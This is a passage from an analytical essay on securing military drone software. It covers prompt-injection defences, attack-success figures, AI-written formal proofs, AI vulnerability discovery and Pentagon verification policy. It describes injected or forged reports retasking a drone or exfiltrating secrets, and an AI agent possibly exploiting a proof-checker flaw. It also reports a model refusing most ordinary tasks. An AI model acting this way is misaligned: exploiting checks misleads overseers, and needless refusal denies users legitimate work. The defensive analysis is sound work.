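False information can also affect which of the plan's existing steps are carried out. If the plan sends the drone north when a report mentions air defences in the south, an enemy can send it north by getting false air defences into the report. Peters-Gill and colleagues don't count this as a failure of CaMeL, because the planning model wrote both options, but a commander might well do so.

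Officers can approve exceptions, but people tend to approve whatever they are asked to. Kim and colleagues cite Anthropic as reporting that users approve about 93% of its programming agent's permission requests and pay less attention as the requests accumulate. Flowsh helps by asking less often, making 1.2 requests per completed office task compared with 6.7 for a system that asked about everything it couldn't guarantee. In 39 of 45 attacks, its first request was about the attack itself. But the researchers simulated an approver who never made a mistake, and an officer dealing with hundreds of targets a day will sometimes make mistakes.

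Dongol shows that if an officer approves a general request to use a tool, such as "send one message", an injected instruction can use that permission to send a secret instead of the intended message. Approving the exact message prevents this, although an attacker who can time the messages may still learn whether a secret matches the approved text.

Somebody also has to write the policies and decide which sources to trust. Dongol warns that a calendar isn't a trusted source if outsiders can send invitations to it. The same concern applies to an allied army's reporting network. If the policy treats the network as trusted and the enemy breaks into it, the system will let a forged report retask the drone. But officers will have to approve many ordinary requests if the network is treated as untrusted.

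### The case for training and testing

Given these drawbacks, many developers rely mainly on training models to resist injected instructions and testing how well they resist. An agent trained this way doesn't need a fixed plan, so it can change course as it gets new information, and nobody has to write a policy that covers every situation. A well-trained model might also detect that a report contradicts the others, which a label can't show.

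The best recent figures come from Peters-Gill and colleagues, who ran 949 attacks on each of five models without CaMeL:

| Model | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% |
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% |

The two strongest models did far better than GPT-4.1, which is evidence for the training approach. But a model can resist attacks for reasons other than good judgement. Fable 5 refused 52 of the 97 ordinary tasks, perhaps because they looked like a security test. Flash Lite completed only 28% of the ordinary tasks, so it may have been too weak to carry out some of the attackers' instructions.

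The attacks were also fixed in advance, whereas an enemy can study a model and adjust. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn against reading GPT-5.5's result as general resistance, since a large test with adaptive attackers found successful attacks on every leading model. Dongol cites a study in which such attackers got past twelve recent defences. Even a low rate of successful attacks may be too high in war, because sending another forged message takes almost no effort. If each attempt has a 1.5% chance of success and the attempts are independent, 50 attempts give the enemy a 53% chance of succeeding at least once.

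Repeated attacks don't weaken a policy enforced outside the model, so it makes sense to put one around the few tool calls that could do serious harm, such as retasking a drone or sending out secrets, and to rely on training for the rest. Forged reports that contain no instructions to the model still require testing. A red team could plant some in an exercise and count how often officers act on the model's summaries of them.

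## The cost of proof and its adoption by armed forces

Command handlers, model loaders, safety monitors and the software that enforces an agent's policies are ordinary programs, so engineers know how to verify them, but until recently hardly anyone could afford to. According to *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025), verifying the seL4 kernel's 8,700 lines of C took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof. Each line of C therefore needed about 23 lines of proof and half a day of expert work. At that rate, a program of a million lines would take about 2,300 person-years, which helps explain why the HACMS researchers verified a kernel and a few critical components instead of all the helicopter's software.

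A proof also covers only the analysed version of the code. One change to seL4's specification, for the work on timing channels, broke the existing proofs in more than 685 places. Armed forces that want frequent updates would have to repair proofs repeatedly. More than 80 Pentagon programmes now follow a policy that requires them to deliver working software at least once a year, according to Shull, who directs the department's work on advanced computing and software.

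### Proofs written by AI

In October 2026 Anthropic and the verification company Theorem showed that AI can do most of this work. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) announced that Claude had proved security properties in the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. The libraries belong to OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that fuzzes widely used software. Each comes with small test programs that pass arbitrary data to the library so that testers can watch for crashes. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) explains that the team turned 239 of these tests into theorems of this form:

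for every input smaller than 64 MB, the program exits normally.

A normal exit means no crash, no memory-safety error and no failed assertion (a check in the code that stops the program when something is wrong). If the reconnaissance drone's image parser had such a proof, and its computer matched the proof's assumptions, no image file below that size could crash the parser or corrupt its memory.

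Claude wrote the proofs for the theorem prover Rocq, and Rocq's kernel, the small core that verifies each step, checked them against the stated properties. This checking makes a language model suitable for the work. Ten months earlier, Kleppmann (2025) had argued in *Prediction* that it doesn't matter if a model invents nonsense, because the checker rejects any invalid proof and the model has to try again.

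The project took a few weeks. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, puts its output at a billion lines of Rocq, or about four million per theorem. Claude also found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years and patched some of them. A proof about a patched library doesn't cover the older version that a weapon may still be running. Claude failed to prove some of its targets, and Anthropic is publishing their specifications so that others can try.

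The theorems hold for a simplified computer that runs one program on a RISC-V processor, with a single thread, a fixed amount of memory and a mathematical description of Linux. As Anthropic acknowledges, most people run these libraries on x86 or Arm processors and link them to a different, more complicated version of the standard C library. The theorems also don't show that the output is correct, so an image parser that turned every picture upside down would satisfy them.

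Other teams are already working on the more common processors. Leip (2026), in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, reports a Lean proof about a complete x86 program, from the moment Linux starts it until it exits. x86 code is much harder to verify than RISC-V code. In the standard library that Anthropic's team used, the function that compares two pieces of text has 14 instructions on RISC-V, including 4 jumps. The version that the usual Linux library selected on Zellic's test machine has 316 instructions, including 45 jumps. Zellic and its partner V12 began in mid-September and published six weeks later, which is very fast for a result of this kind. Their theorem is still far from a proof about a ground station. It assumes one particular processor model and no interference from outside the program, and it permits a crash during start-up.

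The most relevant project for a military radio link may be Google DeepMind's. In *AlphaProof Code*, Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026) verified the unmodified main software library of the messaging service Signal in machine code for 64-bit Arm. Beyond the absence of crashes, they proved security properties including forward secrecy, which means that someone who steals the current keys still can't read earlier messages. If a drone were captured, this would protect radio traffic recorded before the capture. They also proved post-compromise security, which lets a conversation become secret again after keys are stolen.

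| Project | What the proof covers | Lines of proof |
|---|---|---|
| seL4, 2009 | The kernel's C code does only what its specification allows | 200,000 |
| Anthropic and Theorem, 2026 | 239 test programs exit normally on every input under 64 MB | About 1 billion |
| Google DeepMind, 2026 | Signal's library keeps its messages secret and authenticates the participants | About 6.5 million |

These projects proved different things, so the ratio of their costs would not show how much cheaper proof has become. Never crashing is a far weaker property than seL4's functional correctness. Still, work that once took specialists years now takes agents weeks. The same is true of repairs if an agent can simply rewrite a proof after each change to the code, but nobody can be sure of this yet, because the results are only weeks old and the software has hardly changed since.

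DARPA's PROVERS programme similarly aims to let engineers without training in logic build and maintain verified software. Collins Aerospace's work with seL4 is part of it. *Escaping Isla Nublar* describes CNnotator, a smaller tool with the same aim, built by the company Galois. CNnotator picks a C function and prompts a language model to state what memory the function needs and what it gives back. It then runs the function on memory that fits the description and checks at each stage that the function handles the memory correctly. If the check fails, the model tries again. The models had never learned the notation for these statements, so Galois's engineer gave them a tutorial. CNnotator tests the statements without proving them, but writing them is a large part of the labour in a proof.

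### Cheaper attacks

AI has also made attacks easier. In April 2026 Anthropic gave about 50 organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model it had not released to the public, so that they could find flaws in their own software before attackers did. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that Mozilla fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of Firefox while testing the model, over ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with an older Claude model. The UK's AI Security Institute found that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both of the institute's simulated multi-step cyberattacks, so the model can exploit flaws as well as find them.

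Anthropic also searched more than 1,000 open-source projects itself. The table shows its May count of flaws that Mythos Preview rated high or critical. It also shows a later count from Anthropic's public dashboard (2026), which covers flaws of every severity and includes the work of other Claude models.

| | 22 May 2026, high or critical | 2 November 2026, all severities |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate flaws | 6,202 | 37,966 |
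| Reviewed by people | 1,752 (28%) | 6,376 (17%) |
| Confirmed as real | 1,587 (91% of those reviewed) | 6,009 (94% of those reviewed) |
| Reported to developers | 530 | 5,087 |
| Patched | 75 | 629 |

If the remaining candidates are real flaws at the same rate as the reviewed ones, there are about 30,000 more. This estimate is rough because reviewers prioritized the most serious cases, and the confirmed total includes some flaws that developers already knew about or do not intend to fix.

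In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security writer Bruce Schneier (2026) distrusted the early figures and found it strange that developers had patched so few of the flaws. He also criticised Anthropic for withholding the details and rejected the idea that Mythos was better at finding flaws than other models. Anthropic has since answered some of these criticisms. It now publishes a hash of each finding, so outsiders can later check that it had the finding when it claimed to, and releases the details once developers have had time to respond. It says few flaws have been patched because volunteers maintain most of this software and already have more reports than they can handle, and some have asked Anthropic to slow down.

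Armed forces patch software even more slowly than open-source projects do. An open-source project takes two weeks on average to fix a serious flaw found by Mythos Preview, and Anthropic normally publishes a flaw 90 days after finding it. DARPA's *Accelerating cyber resilience* (2025) reports that testing a typical software upgrade for an older weapon can take 12 to 18 months. If a weapon contains a library with a published flaw and waits for its next upgrade, the enemy may know about the flaw for nine months or more before the weapon gets the fix. An air force can rush an urgent patch, but it can't do that thousands of times a year.

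This strengthens the case for proof, which doesn't depend on finding each flaw before the enemy does. But the proof has to rule out the kind of flaw an attacker would use. Mythos Preview found a flaw in how wolfSSL, a cryptography library on billions of devices, checked certificates. The flaw let an attacker forge the certificates that identify websites. A program can accept a forged certificate without crashing or misusing memory, so a theorem like those about the 123 libraries could have been true of wolfSSL despite this flaw.

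### The Pentagon's ladder

The Senate committee ordered a strategy for moving DARPA's research into production and left the Pentagon to work out how. Shull presented a draft of the strategy in May 2026. Its three parts are measuring costs and benefits, fitting the tools into the way programmes already develop software, and giving companies reasons to use them. It names four obstacles: few people in government or industry have the skills, the tools need specialists to integrate them, managers assume the cost and delay are prohibitive, and no policy rewards programmes for trying.

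Shull proposes five "ratcheting levels" to make the subject easier for managers. A programme can begin with cheap methods and move up only as far as the risk justifies. The last column applies the levels to the imaginary reconnaissance drone.

| Level | What a contractor delivers | On the drone |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A description of the system's architecture, extracted automatically | A map of every program and the connections between them |
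| 2 | Descriptions of all valid inputs at every interface | The exact format of each radio message and image file |
| 3 | A certificate of memory safety, for each module and for the whole | Evidence that no input can make the software overwrite memory |
| 4 | Models of the system and proofs of stated properties | A proof that no unsigned command reaches the flight controller |
| 5 | Specifications of correct behaviour, with proofs of security against defined threat models | A proof that the command handler meets its full specification even if an attacker controls the detector |

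The lower levels are realistic for many programmes. For the third, the slides suggest Rust, a programming language whose compiler rejects most memory errors, so engineers would not have to write any proofs. However, a buyer may mistake a low level for a general certificate of security. PX4 could pass the first three levels and still execute unsigned commands from anyone within radio range, because none of those levels requires commands to be signed. The map at the first level might help a careful reader notice the gap, but only the fourth level would require someone to state the rule that commands must be signed.

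Shull offers some evidence that the methods are worth using. DARPA has passed its tools to more than 20 acquisition programmes, and a 2025 Pentagon assessment of a product built with formal methods found benefits for cost, quality and schedule, though the slides give no figures. Shull also asks the audience how the government should describe the requirements for a "cyber resiliency block upgrade" (a package of resiliency improvements to an existing system), and how it would know if the upgrade had worked. While these questions remain open, the Pentagon can't write formal verification into many contracts.

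### The Reaper pilot

Better evidence should come mainly from trials on systems in service. DARPA's *Resilient Software Systems Capstone* describes jointly funded projects of about 24 months with each of the armed services. The projects will measure how much time, money and expertise the tools need and how much resilience they add. DARPA also wants to speed up the authority to operate, the official permission a military system needs before it can be used, and to write a guide for other programmes.

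The US Air Force was the first to choose a weapon for the tools, the MQ-9 Reaper, a large armed drone made by General Atomics. The tools work on the Reaper's existing source code. They generate a model of what the software does, test that behaviour for safety and stability, and can produce some of the documents that officials need to grant airworthiness certificates and authority to operate. Engineers could then find faults while writing the code and have less to test at the end. If this cut an 18-month test cycle by a third, fixes would reach the aircraft six months sooner, which may matter as much for security as the proofs do.

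The Air Force announced the project in June 2025, so full results are unlikely before the middle of 2027, and none were public by early December 2026. The Air Force chose the Reaper because the aircraft and the organisation that runs it presented fewer obstacles than others would, so the results may make the method look better than it is. Success with the Reaper would be weaker evidence that the method would work on, for example, a thirty-year-old missile whose programmers have retired.

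DARPA also plans the Accelerator, a group of smaller 18-month projects that will probably provide the clearest evidence. As in HACMS, a red team attacks the system, engineers apply the tools, and the system is then assessed again. The published plan doesn't mention an unverified system for comparison, which HACMS also lacked, so the results may not show how much the proofs themselves contribute.

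The European Union takes a different approach, relying on product law. Its Cyber Resilience Act requires makers to sell digital products without *known* exploitable vulnerabilities, and European standards bodies are drafting a standard that applies the Act to operating systems. The Senate committee wanted proof that no exploitable vulnerabilities exist, which is a much stricter requirement. The Act exempts products made only for defence, but a drone maker who buys civilian components would still get some benefit from it. Other protections also require no proofs. Anthropic recommends that people who run networks use protections that include those of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre and its American counterparts, such as safer default settings, multi-factor authentication and thorough logs. These limit the damage from flaws nobody has fixed yet.

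### Specifications become the expensive part

The strongest objection to cheap proofs is that they make it easy to prove the wrong thing. In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026), who write for a company that sells verification, welcome AI-written proofs for finding bugs. But they argue that the hard part is now writing the specification, describing the system and choosing the assumptions.

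A small mistake in any of these can make a theorem worthless. Suppose the rule is that the drone executes no unsigned command once its signing key is loaded, but an error in the engineers' model of the drone means that the key never finishes loading. The checker accepts the theorem, which is true only because the situation it describes never arises in the model. The real drone does load its key, and the theorem does not guarantee that it will then reject unsigned commands. A human expert who spent a year on the proof would probably become suspicious when it turned out to be so easy, but an agent that only has to satisfy the checker has no reason to question it.

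Keles believes the old way of catching such mistakes is failing. People trusted seL4 and CompCert because other researchers had spent years reviewing them and building on them, and even then they had bugs. Keles guesses that AI has multiplied the volume of "formally verified" software by perhaps a thousand, while the number of experts who can review it has not kept pace. The proof checker also needs scrutiny, because an AI agent that tries millions of proofs might stumble on a flaw in the checker and exploit it. Keles wants people to stop calling software "formally verified" and instead name the properties proved and the assumptions behind the proof. This would be a good rule for military contracts, and it might have prevented the confusion over lean-zip's archive parser.

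Chaudhuri and colleagues' 6.5 million lines of proof rest on about 26,000 lines of specifications and processor descriptions, and people have to trust only the shorter part. A human guided the agent that wrote the specifications, and the system accepted a proof only if its theorem matched the approved version, so the agents couldn't weaken a theorem to make it easier to prove. Engineers can also test a specification by putting a known flaw back into the code. If the proof still succeeds, the specification is too weak. But 26,000 lines is still about three times the length of the original seL4 kernel, and to get the benefits, a programme has to pay people who can read them.

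### Joining the parts

Cheap proofs of components may also give false confidence in the whole system, which was the point of Anjana Rajan's warning to the seL4 summit about local correctness. Suppose one company supplies a verified altimeter program that reports height in feet, and another supplies a verified monitor that takes height in metres and starts recovery at 40. Both proofs are correct, but the monitor will not act until the drone is at 40 feet, or about 12 metres, and the drone will hit the ground.

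Contracts between components, like those in HACMS, can catch this kind of error if they specify units. They also require someone with authority over all the suppliers, and in a weapons programme arranging that is often harder than doing the mathematics. Shull's third level requires memory safety in each module and across the whole system. The fifth could cover the whole drone if the buyer wrote the threat model to include it, but a contractor would find it much easier to deliver separate proofs.

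### Old weapons

Many weapons run code that was not designed to be proved correct, and its original specification may be lost or may never have existed. Engineers could convert such software in stages, as Boeing did with the Little Bird's. They could also use the newer tools to prove properties of the machine code directly, whatever language or compiler produced it. They would still need a mathematical description of the weapon's processor, which they would have to write from scratch for a rare or obsolete chip, and someone would have to decide what the old code was supposed to do. After twenty years, crews may depend on behaviour that the code's designers would have called a bug.

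Money may also go to verifying software that nobody uses. In *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?*, astrangeattractor recommends verifying only widely used programs of fewer than 200,000 lines, and only with a definite plan for getting the verified version adopted. Verifying 200,000 lines at seL4's old rate would have taken about 460 person-years, so even this cautious advice depends on AI tools doing much of the work. For an army, the obvious candidates are the radio protocol, the image parsers and the program that loads the model, because many kinds of drone can share them.

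### The share for learned components

This spending does not by itself make neural networks safer. Shull's five levels don't mention learned components, and DARPA's descriptions of the Capstone, the Accelerator and the Reaper project cover only ordinary software. The descriptions include no budget from which to calculate the share for learned components, but judging by the work they describe, it is close to zero. DARPA funds work on neural networks separately. The three SABER contracts announced so far total $12.6 million and pay for attacks on learned components, not proofs about them.

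The levels could accommodate such proofs with little change. The fourth level requires proofs of stated properties but doesn't specify the kind of program, so a contractor could submit a proof about a small collision-avoidance or taxiing network, where verifiers already work well. For a large image detector, the contractor would have to submit test results or a proof about the monitor around it.
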